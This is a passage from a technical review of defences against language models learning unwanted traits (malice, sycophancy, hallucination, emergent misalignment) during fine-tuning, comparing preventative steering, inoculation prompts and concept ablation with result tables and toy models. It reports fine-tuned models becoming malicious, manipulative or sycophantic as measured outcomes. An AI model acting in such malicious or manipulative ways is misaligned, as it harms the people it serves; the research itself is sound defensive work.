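A larger coefficient gives more protection, but it can stop the model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. To measure this effect, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and trained the model on those. Writing in capitals is harmless and unrelated to malice, so a selective defence should keep the model from learning malice while still letting it learn to write in capitals. A program measures the share of letters in capitals, so this part of the test doesn't depend on any judge.

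| Steering coefficient | "Evil" expression after training on the evil answers | Capitals after training on the same answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 63.3 | 97.2% |
| 1.5 | 44.5 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50.8% |
| 9 | 2.8 | 9.0% |

Each row combines two training runs, one on the original answers and one on the capitalised answers.

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 lowers the malice by 28 points and removes almost none of the capitals. Above 1, the loss of capitals grows quickly. The step from 1.5 to 2 removes another 11 points of malice and 29 points of capitals, and at a coefficient of 3 only 11.5% of the letters are capitals. No setting in the table blocks nearly all of the malice and keeps most of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. A developer who needs the model to learn what else is in the data would probably stop at 1 or 1.5, and one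 who cares only about keeping malice out could go up to 9.

Most of the results below use a coefficient of 2, which is not a recommended value. Grant and colleagues chose it because the loss of capitals it caused was closest to that caused by the inoculation prompts they were comparing it with.

The steered model's scores also vary widely around their average of 33.3. About 30% of its answers still score 50 or more. Ten answers to one question about handling conflicts between groups ranged from a harmless 0 to an openly manipulative 90. The model is therefore usually harmless but sometimes malicious, which may be worse in practice than being slightly unpleasant all the time.

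Milder training data requires less steering. When the training answers were manipulative rather than openly cruel, the model's score reached only 34.3 after fine-tuning without steering, and steering with a coefficient of 2 during fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3.

The useful range of coefficients also has an upper limit. At 100 and above, the judge gave the trained models at most 0.3 for malice, but their answers were strings of unrelated code fragments and scored zero for coherence. A trait score therefore means little without a coherence score. At a coefficient of 2, coherence was 86.0, compared with about 91 for the undefended model.

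### Other models and other traits

A coefficient that works in one model may be too weak in another. For each of three further models, Grant and colleagues chose a coefficient by the same capital-letters test, and then also tried 9:

| Model | Layer | Chosen coefficient | Evil, no defence | Evil, chosen coefficient | Evil, coefficient 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 of 28 | 2 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 2.8 |
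| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 26 of 36 | 2 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 34 of 48 | 3 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23 of 32 | 6 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 |

Protection is weaker in the three added models, but they also keep more of the habit of writing in capitals. At the chosen coefficients, they still wrote between 93% and 99% of their letters in capitals, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about half of the habit. For Llama, however, the coefficient of 9 lowered coherence from 90.6 to 78.6.

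The effect of steering varies even more between traits than between models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a coefficient of 2 blocked three stylistic habits that undefended training had instilled, reducing the scores for talking like a pirate, answering in Spanish and writing in capitals to 0.0. Steering can also block one trait while letting the model learn another. When the training answers were both capitalised and in Spanish, a coefficient of 1 along the capital-letters vector almost entirely prevented the capitals (0.3), but the model still learned to answer in Spanish (95.1). Sycophancy responded more like malice, falling from 94.2 to 37.1 at a coefficient of 2. Hallucination fell only from 99.3 without a defence to 86.0 at a coefficient of 9.

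One possible explanation is that a style is a single, simple property that one vector mostly captures, while hallucination may involve several things at once. This is a guess, and the gradient measurements in the next section complicate it.

Riché and colleagues also used preventative steering, with a coefficient of 5, on nine training sets that each combine a trait to keep with a trait to avoid. It was one of the two best existing methods they tested, although its results varied widely between sets.

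### Teaching new facts

The evil answers are an artificial case, because a developer would want nothing in them except the capitals. More often, the data are good and the trait is a side effect of training on them. For example, a company may want to teach a model about events after its training cutoff. The model cannot distinguish true statements about these events from invented ones, so training it to make the true ones might also make it more likely to invent things.

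In September 2025, two of the researchers who introduced preventative steering published a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and turn each one into 20 question-and-answer conversations. After fine-tuning, they asked about each fact in wording not used in the training data. They scored hallucination on 20 other questions, with ten answers to each, and used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for wider damage.

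They compared preventative steering with inference-time steering, which subtracts the hallucination vector from the finished model as it answers. The two methods need different coefficients, so the fair comparison is at the point where each one brings hallucination back to its level before fine-tuning, a score of about 20:

| Model | Steering coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
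| Before fine-tuning | none | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | 2 | 37% |

(Accuracy starts at 6% rather than zero because a model can infer some later events from earlier ones.)

Plain fine-tuning added 87 percentage points, of which preventative steering kept 73 and inference-time steering kept 31. Inference-time steering also lowered MMLU accuracy considerably, while preventative steering preserved it at every coefficient tested. The vector that makes a model less likely to make things up probably also makes it less likely to state something it learned recently. Inference-time steering applies this vector when the model has to recall the fact, whereas preventative steering has removed it by then.

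The 14-point drop in accuracy on questions about recent events is the same kind of drawback as the lost capitals, though smaller. Depending on the use, a model that answers 93% of these questions correctly but makes up more answers elsewhere could be better or worse than one that answers 79% correctly and makes up no more than before.

### Steering when the data may be harmless

A developer often doesn't know whether a dataset will cause a trait, so it matters what steering does when the dataset wouldn't cause it. The same two researchers repeated the procedure with three sets of medical questions. One set had answers with mistakes, which induce bad traits, another had correct answers, and the last had answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers should hardly change the model's behaviour, so any change after steered training would come mostly from the vector.

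As expected, plain fine-tuning on the correct answers or the self-written ones did not induce malice, sycophancy or hallucination. Malice was already close to zero and stayed there with steering. The original model's sycophancy and hallucination scores were above zero, and steering lowered them to roughly zero. MMLU accuracy barely changed.

Steering may do little damage to a model's general knowledge, but MMLU is a narrow test of side effects. A model whose hallucination score drops to zero might have become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it might just decline more questions. A multiple-choice test would not distinguish the two. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests without changing its MMLU score.

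The drop below the original level also shows that the vector does more than cancel the influence of the data. The same happened with optimism, another trait Grant and colleagues tested. The original model scored 77.7, undefended training on optimistic answers raised this to 88.7, and steered training lowered it to 67.5. Such a drop is fine for sycophancy, but with a trait that is useful in moderation, the developer would have to tune the coefficient to avoid overshooting.

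### Reducing a trait the model already has

If steering can push a trait below its starting level, it might also repair a model that has already acquired the trait. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the evil answers with no defence, which brought its trait score to 91.7, and then trained it on the same answers again. This second round left the score at 91.4 without the vector and 61.0 points lower with the vector at a coefficient of 2. Further training on evil answers therefore made the model much less evil, as long as the vector was added during training and removed afterwards.

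The reduction grows with the coefficient, from 8.9 points at 0.5 to 88.4 points at 9. At each coefficient, the reduction is within 2.8 points of the malice that the same coefficient prevents in a model that starts out harmless. The final level of malice therefore depends on the coefficient and hardly at all on the level at which the model started. Similarly, with the toy loss ½(s − 3)², adding 2v during training makes s settle at 1 whether it starts at 2 or 3.

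Other starting points gave similar results. A model that had acquired moderate malice (34.3) from the milder data fell to 2.1 after a defended second round of training, compared with 30.3 after an undefended one. Pirate speech fell from 87.9 to 12.9, and the use of capital letters from 97.8 to 25.1. Hallucination was again the exception and did not fall. Inoculation prompts can prevent a trait about as well as adding the direction, but they removed much less of an existing trait.

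This could help a developer who inherits a fine-tuned model and has the data that spoiled it but no clean replacement. It requires a vector for the trait. In these experiments the vector came from the original, harmless model, so it evidently still works after one round of bad fine-tuning. Heavier retraining might change the activations enough that the developer would need to extract the vector again.

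### Why the vector has to match the trait

The vector might protect the model simply by marking the training context. The model would learn to be malicious when the vector is present and to behave normally when it is absent. Any conspicuous vector would then have the same effect.

The controls mostly rule this out, since a random vector and a sycophancy vector, each the same length as the "evil" vector, barely reduced malice. Grant and colleagues also tried the sycophancy vector at its original length with larger coefficients. Even at a coefficient of 5, the model trained on evil answers scored 81.4 for malice, while the "evil" vector lowered the score to 44.5 at a coefficient of only 1.5.

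The reverse does not work the same way. On sycophantic data, training without a vector gave a sycophancy score of 94.1. Adding the sycophancy vector reduced it to 56.2 at a coefficient of 1.5, and adding the "evil" vector reduced it to 59.2 at a coefficient of 5. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in length does not explain the asymmetry. A vector for one trait may therefore give some protection against a second, but only at a high coefficient, and developers can't know in advance which traits are covered unless they measure the gradient first. They also have no vector for a trait that nobody thought of.

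The system prompt matters to some extent. In the main experiments, training and evaluation used the same one, "You are an LLM chatbot." When Grant and colleagues evaluated the steered model under Qwen's default system prompt, its malice score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the malice that survives steering therefore depends on the training prompt. This may be good news, since deployed models usually run under other prompts. It also means that a developer who tests only under a new prompt will miss malice that is still in the weights and returns when somebody uses the old one.

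### One layer or all of them

The results on hallucination do not fit together well. In the fact-learning experiment, preventative steering returned it to its original level at a modest coefficient. In single-layer experiments, including some on the same model, it remained high:

| Experiment | Model | Layer | Coefficient | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 of 28 | 9 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
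| Grant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 26 of 36 | 3 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 of 28 | 3 | over 96 | 77.3 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 3 | over 96 | 94.6 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27 of 48 | 3 | over 96 | 70.0 |

Tang and colleagues still measured hallucination above 96 in all three models at coefficients up to 1.25, the value that was enough in the fact-learning experiment.

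An obvious difference is that the fact-learning experiment steered all the layers at once. Extraction gives a separate vector for each layer, but adding every one of them in full would overshoot, because whatever goes into the residual stream at one layer is still there at the next. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, describe a version that avoids this by adding only the difference between neighbouring layers:

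v_ℓ(inc) = v_ℓ − v_(ℓ−1)

Suppose the vectors at the first three layers are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4). The increments are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3), and by the third layer they add up to (3, 4), which is exactly that layer's own vector. Adding the full vectors would have produced (6, 5). (This counts only the direct additions. Each layer also responds to what the earlier ones have added, so the real displacement will differ somewhat.)

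With increments, every layer receives roughly the shift that the trait would normally cause at that depth. A single injection at the output of layer 20 leaves the first 20 layers unshifted. If hallucination depends on processing in early layers, or in many places, one injection may leave much of that processing unchanged.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in their data. The fact-learning set consists of true statements, and hallucination is a by-product of training on it. The single-layer experiments trained on answers chosen because they were hallucinated, which raised the hallucination score close to the maximum when no steering was applied. Data made a large difference for malice, where the same coefficient at the same layer removed nearly all of the trait when the data were mild but only about two thirds when they were extreme. The weak protection against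 hallucination could be partly due to extreme data.

In experiments on sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tang and colleagues steered the same layer as Grant and colleagues with a larger coefficient (3 instead of 2), but their model ended up more sycophantic (59.8 compared with 37.1). Something other than the layer and the coefficient must explain the difference, perhaps the training settings or the prompts used for extraction. Because these two single-layer experiments differ by over 20 points, it is risky to attribute a difference between single-layer and all-layer experiments to the number of layers.

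In a side experiment on malice, Grant and colleagues steered all 28 layers. They built the vectors from the shift in activations that their inoculation prompts cause, and added them with a coefficient of 1. Malice ended at 13.0, compared with 33.3 when they added the ordinary vector at one layer with a coefficient of 2. This fits the idea that steering more layers gives more protection, but the vectors also differed. And because the additions accumulate from layer to layer, a coefficient of 1 at every layer may well steer the model more strongly than a coefficient of 2 at a single layer.

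Neither Grant and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested whether the number of layers explains the weak protection against hallucination. One could test this by training the same model on the same hallucinated answers, once with a single injection and once with increments at every layer, using coefficients that let both runs learn a harmless habit equally well. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on general knowledge, and Chang and colleagues report that increments at all layers preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering individual layers. This advantage may matter little for preventative steering, since MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any of the single-layer series that Tang and colleagues ran. Still, a developer whose main worry is hallucination has reason to start with all layers, because only that setting returned hallucination to its original level in these experiments.

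## Why adding an unwanted direction keeps the weights from learning it

The earlier toy loss shows the basic reason preventative steering works. When the coefficient can vary, the loss also predicts how the vector should change the training signal, and researchers can measure this change in a real model.

### A model with one weight

Let the toy model's only weight, w, be the amount of the trait it shows. The vector adds ε during training, and the training answers show the trait at level a, so the loss is

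L = ½(w + ε − a)²

Training ends at w = a − ε, which is what remains without the vector. With a = 3 and a model that starts at w = 2, the results are:

| ε | Loss at the start | Push on w at the start | w after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | −4 | −2 |

The push is the negative gradient, a − w − ε, which starts at 1 − ε. At ε = 1, the vector supplies exactly the amount of the trait that the model lacks. The starting loss is then at its minimum of zero, so the model learns nothing and stays at 2. The initial push changes from positive to negative as ε passes 1.

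Training raises the trait without a vector and lowers it at ε = 2, even though the starting loss is 0.5 in both cases. The loss measures only the size of the model's error, not whether the trait is too weak or too strong.

Wichers and colleagues sketched almost the same model for inoculation prompts:

change in the trait = k(T* − T₀)

T* is the level of the trait in the training answers, T₀ is the level the original model shows with the prompt present, and k is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. With k = 1, this is the one-weight model again. At ε = 2, T₀ is 4, so the change is 3 − 4 = −1 and w ends at 1. With k = 0.5, w would end at 1.5.

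To estimate k, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that each showed two traits, and measured eight traits with and without the prompt. Across 32 combinations of trait, prompt and training answers, k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower for large changes. In one case the prompt made the model show more of a trait than the training answers did, and training then reduced the trait, as the formula predicts.

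The formula also applies to traits the developer wants to keep. When the answers were playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity blocked nearly all the brevity but little of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness blocked both. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt probably supplied much of the empathy too.

### Measuring the push in a real model

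A real model has no single weight for malice, but the gradient cosine measures the push on its activations. For the activation h_t at token t, it is positive when the push is towards the trait:

C_t = cos(−∂L/∂h_t, v)

Grant and colleagues average C_t over the answer tokens of 200 training examples, using the original model before fine-tuning. The average along the "evil" direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.0122, so the malicious answers push the model towards malice. Adding the "evil" vector with a coefficient of 2 changed the average to −0.0214, reversing the push. Inoculation prompts brought the average close to zero (0.0023), while the average with neutral prompts was 0.0145.

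These cosines are tiny because an activation has thousands of coordinates and most of the gradient is unrelated to malice. A cosine of 0.01 at a single token could easily be due to chance, but averaging over many tokens mostly cancels out chance variation. The average cosine along a random direction was near zero.

Adding a random vector also creates a push against that vector, even stronger than the push against the "evil" vector when that is added instead. But the data were not pushing the model along the random direction, so there was nothing to reverse, and the push towards malice remained. This fits the earlier result that a random vector gives almost no protection.

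The one-weight model also predicts how the push should change during training. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine at checkpoints, using 100 examples, so the starting value with the vector differs slightly from the one above:

| Training run | Push in the one-weight model, start to end | Gradient cosine, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 to 0 | 0.0122 to −0.0041 |
| Steered, measured with the vector | −1 to 0 | −0.0226 to −0.0040 |
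| Steered, measured without the vector | 1 to 2 | 0.0122 to 0.0308 |

The signs and the trends agree in all three rows. As the steered model adapts to the vector, the push against malice fades. If the developer removed the vector and kept training on the same data, the push towards malice would be stronger than at the start. The developer therefore has to keep the vector in place until training ends.

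The activations moved as predicted. Grant and colleagues projected them onto the "evil" direction after training, with no vector or prompt present. Compared with the original model, the undefended model had moved 5.7 units towards malice, the model trained with inoculation prompts had moved 2.2 units towards it, and the steered model had moved 7.0 units away from it. Prompts seem to prevent most of the movement, whereas the vector reverses it.

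The one-weight model fails at very large coefficients, where it predicts that w keeps falling in proportion to the coefficient. In an ordinary steered run, the projection fell from about −23 to −30 and settled there. At a coefficient of 100, it fell to −862 and the language model produced gibberish. At 5,000, it fluctuated widely and ended at +32.

The gradient at an activation doesn't fully determine how training changes that activation, because all token positions share the same weights and the change at one token also depends on the gradients at the others. Grant and colleagues therefore took a single training step on each of 100 malicious examples, once with the vector and once without, and compared the activations afterwards with the vector removed. At layers 20 and 24, the steered step moved the activations less towards malice, or further away from it, than the unsteered step in every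 example. At layer 16, it did so in 88% of them. These steps updated all the weights with plain gradient descent, while the main experiments trained LoRA adapters with a different optimiser, so the test is a check on the sign of the effect but not its size.

### How the push depends on the loss

In the one-weight model, the push reverses where the starting loss is lowest. The same holds in a transformer, for a simple reason. Raising ε by a small amount δ moves every steered activation by δv. Each move changes the loss by δ times the dot product of v with the gradient at that token, and the changes add up:

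dL/dε = Σ_t (∂L/∂h_t) · v

Suppose an example has three tokens, and the gradients at those tokens have components of −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 along the unit vector v. They sum to −0.3, so raising ε by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the net push on the activations is +0.3, towards the trait. As long as the net push is towards the trait, adding more of v lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where the net push is zero. Adding more of v beyond that point raises the loss, and training then pushes away from the trait.

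This follows from the chain rule, so it holds for any vector and any data. The gradient cosine follows it only approximately, because the cosine weights every token equally, regardless of the size of its gradient, and leaves out prompt tokens. Across 44 curves covering two vectors, two datasets and a range of prompts, Grant and colleagues found that the cosine changed sign within 0.41 of the coefficient with the lowest loss, and typically within 0.18.

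For the "evil" vector on malicious data, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. When inoculation prompts were also present, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.25, apparently because the prompts already supplied part of the malice and the vector had less to add.

### Whether the vector explains the trait away

The most common explanation of preventative steering is that the vector "explains away" the trait. If this temporary vector already accounts for the malice in the training answers, the weights have less to learn.

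Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*. A training step is proportional to the gradient of the loss, so a model that already predicts harmful answers well will hardly change when trained on them. They trained a small set of extra parameters on 100 harmful examples until the model gave harmful answers, switched these parameters on while fine-tuning the main weights, and switched them off afterwards. This kept Llama2-7B-Chat from learning harmful behaviour from 1,000 further examples. They called the extra parameters "security vectors", but these are weights, not a direction in activation space. Because the extra parameters are trained to lower the loss on harmful data, they correspond to ε = 1 in the one-weight model.

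Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompts in a similar way. The prompt narrows the gap between how much of the trait the model shows and how much the data contain, so training pushes the model less toward showing the trait in general. They add that something in the context may still trigger the trait after training. The one-weight model behaves the same way, since adding 2 back to a model that ended at w = 1 restores the full 3.

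Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, state the idea formally for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They score an answer by how much more probable the vector makes it:

A = log p(answer, with the vector) − log p(answer, without it)

They then put the difference in score between the two answers, ΔA, into the loss:

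−log σ(βΔ + λΔA)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), Δ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the preferred answer, and β and λ are constants. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ. At the start Δ is zero, so 1 − σ is 0.5 without the correction. Suppose the preferred answer is the more flattering one, and a sycophancy vector makes it four times as probable while leaving the probability of the rejected answer unchanged. Then ΔA = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and with λ = 1, 1 − σ falls to 0.2. The model learns less from this pair because flattery already accounts for much of the preference.

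The pressure from a single pair approaches zero as ΔA grows, but never reverses. Explaining away in this sense can keep a trait at its starting level, but it doesn't obviously explain why sycophancy and optimism fell below theirs under preventative steering.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the approach by planting five traits, including formality and overconfidence, in 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering, inoculation prompts and a direct correction to the reward all reduced the traits substantially. This is good evidence that the methods work, but they could work for some other reason. If the explanation is right, adding the vector should also lower the loss on trait-expressing answers.

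Grant and colleagues measured this on the malicious data before training. The losses are averages per answer token in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and the third column converts each into a typical token probability:

| Added to the original model | Loss | Typical probability | Malice after training, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.358 | 3.5% | 34% |
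| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | 2.2% | 95% |
| "Evil" vector, coefficient 2 | 3.968 | 1.9% | 36% |
| Random vector of equal length | 3.938 | 1.9% | 98% |

As the explanation predicts, inoculation prompts make the malicious answers more probable, and the model learns less malice. The "evil" vector protects about equally well but makes the same answers less probable. The random vector raises the loss by nearly as much as the "evil" vector but gives almost no protection, so higher loss doesn't explain the protection either.

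Adding the "evil" vector lowers the loss at coefficients up to about 1, with the lowest loss at 0.75. But protection kept improving at coefficients well above 1, while the starting loss rose. Explaining away therefore can't be the only reason the vector protects the model, because protection would then peak near 0.75. The one-weight model explains this better. In that model, the vector supplies malice that the weights would otherwise have learned, until the coefficient reaches the point of lowest loss. At larger coefficients the vector supplies too much, and the weights learn to counteract it.

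Whether the coefficient is past the minimum therefore matters more than whether the loss ends up above or below its undefended level. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a coefficient of 2 protected the model even though it lowered the loss by 0.112. That coefficient was already well past the point where the cosine changes sign. The one-weight model follows the same pattern at ε = 1.5, where the starting loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 but the push is −0.5.

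These losses are averages over all answer tokens, and many tokens in a malicious answer are ordinary words. The vector might make the malicious words more probable and the ordinary ones much less probable, in which case it would still reduce the need for the weights to learn the malice. Grant and colleagues left this open, but measuring the loss separately on the malicious words would largely settle it.

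The distinction between supplying a trait and oversupplying it may also explain why steering can repair an already malicious model, while prompts barely can. On moderately malicious data, the cosine was 0.0141 for the original model but −0.0039 for a model that had already learned from those data. The trained model already gave malicious answers high probability, so a prompt could reduce the loss only a little. A prompt asking for malice presumably adds little to an already malicious model. The vector adds the same εv whether or not the model is already malicious, and it pushed the model away from malice 2.6 to 3.0 times as strongly as the most effective prompt did.

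### Using the cosine as a forecast

Measuring the gradient cosine takes one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred examples. A full training run in these experiments processes about 70 times as many examples as a measurement on 200, so a developer could check several vectors and coefficients before training.

This explanation's best result so far is a correct prediction of whether one trait's vector protects against learning another trait. Grant and colleagues added the "evil" vector to the original model and ran it on sycophantic data. At a coefficient of 5, the cosine along the sycophancy direction became strongly negative, reaching −0.037 or lower at some layers. When they added the sycophancy vector and ran the model on malicious data, the cosine along the "evil" direction was still positive at layer 20 (0.007). This suggests that the "evil" vector should protect against sycophancy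 but the sycophancy vector should not protect against malice. Fine-tuning produced this asymmetry, which a developer could not have predicted from the names of the traits.

The record is more mixed when each trait has its own vector. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a coefficient of 9 for hallucination and 2 for the rest:

| Trait | Cosine without the vector | Cosine with the vector | Trait expression after training, without and with the vector |
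|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.012 | −0.021 | 91.6 and 32.8 |
| Pirate speech | 0.023 | −0.052 | 87.9 and 0.0 |
| Capital letters | 0.006 | −0.024 | 97.8 and 0.0 |
| Optimism | 0.006 | −0.033 | 88.7 and 67.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.001 | −0.023 | 94.2 and 37.1 |
| Spanish | 0.001 | 0.002 | 79.2 and 0.0 |
| Hallucination | 0.009 | −0.044 | 99.3 and 86.0 |

For the first four traits, steering changes the cosine from positive to negative and reduces the trait. Sycophancy is a partial exception, because training without steering made the model highly sycophantic even though the cosine was already slightly negative.

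The vector blocks the Spanish trait completely, but the cosine barely moves at a coefficient of 2, so a developer who tried only that coefficient would wrongly forecast that the vector would fail. That coefficient happens to fall in a narrow range where the loss briefly stops rising. The cosine is −0.092 at a coefficient of 1.5 and −0.053 at 3, so a developer who tried several coefficients would have made the right forecast.

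Hallucination is the more worrying failure because steering hardly helps, even though the cosine moves further in the favourable direction than it does for most of the other traits. One possible reason is that adding a vector at one layer lowers the cosine only from that layer onward, as Grant and colleagues found for malice. If hallucination develops largely in earlier layers, a measurement at layer 20 would miss the problem. Nobody has tested this directly.

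The forecast was correct for hallucination in Qwen3-4B. Steering failed there because the push was already away from hallucination without the vector, which left nothing to reverse. In the same model, steering reversed the push along the pirate direction and nearly eliminated pirate speech. Both measurements average the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine, so their values are not comparable with those in the table. The sycophancy result also shows that steering does not always fail when there is no push to reverse.

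A developer can also predict protection by measuring how strongly the prompt or vector brings out the trait in the original model. For prompts, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between this strength and the protection after training, across four settings. The correlation was weakest for sycophancy, where prompts that brought out no sycophancy protected poorly but stronger prompts gave mixed results. This test would have wrongly ruled out the pirate vector in Qwen3-4B, which produced no pirate speech when added to the original model. The gradient measurement was correct for that vector, so it makes sense to use both tests.

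The cosine is also measured before training, so it misses differences between defences that appear only over many steps. On sycophantic data, training with one fixed inoculation prompt left a sycophancy score of 5.6 on average, while training with five prompts, one drawn at random for each example, left 79.5. Yet the starting cosine for the set of five was within the range for the single prompts. Grant and colleagues suspect that a fixed prompt works better because it stays the same from step to step.

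### What a single direction leaves out

A larger shift in the cosine does not mean better protection. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 6 took the cosine to −0.065, three times as far below zero as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the trained Llama model was more malicious than the Qwen model (55.8 compared with 33.3). A single inoculation prompt moved the Llama model's cosine only to −0.006, yet left almost no malice (0.9). The sign of the cosine helps judge whether a vector is likely to work, but its size is a poor basis for comparing vectors with prompts or one model with another.

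One reason may be that so little of the vector's effect on the gradient lies along the trait direction. Grant and colleagues compared the gradient with and without the "evil" vector on 200 examples and looked for the directions in which it changed most. A single direction accounted for 65% of the change, measured by squared length. Its cosine with the "evil" direction was 0.254, so only about 6.5% of that main change lay along the "evil" direction. For the whole gradient change, the share is at most about 8%. The one-weight model describes only this small share.

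Inoculation prompts and steering vectors can evidently give similar protection while changing the training signal in different ways. Grant and colleagues built all-layer vectors from the activation shift that the prompts cause. These vectors protected the model well, but the gradient under them was less similar to the gradient under the prompts (average cosine 0.43) than the undefended gradient was (0.67).

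Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments on malice in one 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. Experiments on other traits and models mainly measured the cosine before training and the behaviour afterwards. Even for malice, the gradient's component along the trait direction explains only part of the protection, because deleting that component during steered training weakened the protection without removing it.

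## Projecting the direction out of activations or gradients

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait direction during training, whereas preventative steering adds it. With both methods, the developer stops using the intervention at deployment.

### What the projection does in each pass

On the forward pass, the method multiplies each activation h at the chosen layers by

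P = I − QQᵀ

where Q holds the unwanted directions, as before. For a single unit vector v, P is I − vvᵀ. If v = (1, 0), the first coordinate becomes zero and the second doesn't change, so (2, 1) becomes (0, 1).

The loss now depends on h only through Ph. If g is the gradient at the projected activation, the chain rule gives Pᵀg as the gradient at h, which equals Pg because P is symmetric. With g = (−0.4, −0.3), the earlier layers receive (0, −0.3). Without the projection, gradient descent would also push the activation towards the trait.

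Layers after the projection can still add a component along v, and nothing blocks their gradients until the next projection, so a developer who wants to keep the direction out has to project at several layers. Riché and colleagues project at three layers, as Casademunt and colleagues did, and Nadaf projects at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48.

### Choosing what to remove

Casademunt and colleagues compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the task data. One of their two methods for finding directions, principal component analysis, picks out the directions along which the activations differ most. A person or another model then reads the text that activates each direction most strongly and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept.

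Task data often also contain a wanted trait, so some of the largest differences may reflect that trait. Riché and colleagues avoid this by taking the differences from a LoRA adapter trained on separate data for the unwanted trait alone. They generate answers to 512 prompts with the adapter attached and keep the five largest components at each layer. A judge model reads the 20 passages that most strongly activate each end of a component and rates their relevance to the unwanted concept from 0 to 100. They add the component to Q if either end scores at least 70. They leave a layer unchanged if none of its components pass, so the method can remove much more in one experiment than in another.

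Nadaf finds the subspace using only the original model, before any fine-tuning. The model processes the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that describes the speaker as careful. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking.

Removing this subspace while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0% and raised coherence from 85.9 to 96.3. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left misalignment at 27.5%. But removing the original subspace also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, and its adherence to that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf scored adherence on the same alignment scale as misalignment, so a model that became better behaved everywhere would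 automatically lose adherence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the projection can remove the broad side effects while keeping the narrow habit.

The timing of the projection also matters. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. The subspace seems to matter more for learning the trait than for expressing it, although projection at inference may be a weaker intervention.

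### What one direction leaves behind

A single direction may not contain the whole concept. Suppose we remove v = (1, 0), but movement along u = (0.6, 0.8) also produces the trait. Projecting v out of u leaves (0, 0.8). A training signal of one unit along u also reaches the earlier layers as (0, 0.8), which moves the activation 0.64 units along u. The model can therefore still learn the trait, but more slowly.

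To remove u as well, we would add (0, 1) to Q, but in two dimensions that leaves nothing. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so removing a few more directions leaves most of the space intact, but the developer has to find those directions.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalises 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of projecting them out. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The penalty prevented most emergent misalignment during one pass over the data, but misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even with strong penalties. This can happen when some of the relevant features are missed.

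Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, so its return did not depend on later layers learning to work around the penalty. When they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's for each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. The signal was therefore already present at layer 20, but the 20 penalised features did not capture it. They searched again and found other features at that layer that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. Projection might fail in the same way, although this experiment did not test it.

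### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure defines precisely what it means to remove a concept. *LEACE* (2023) calls activations linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the label can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as hinge loss or cross-entropy. This holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the class mean, and the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average output.

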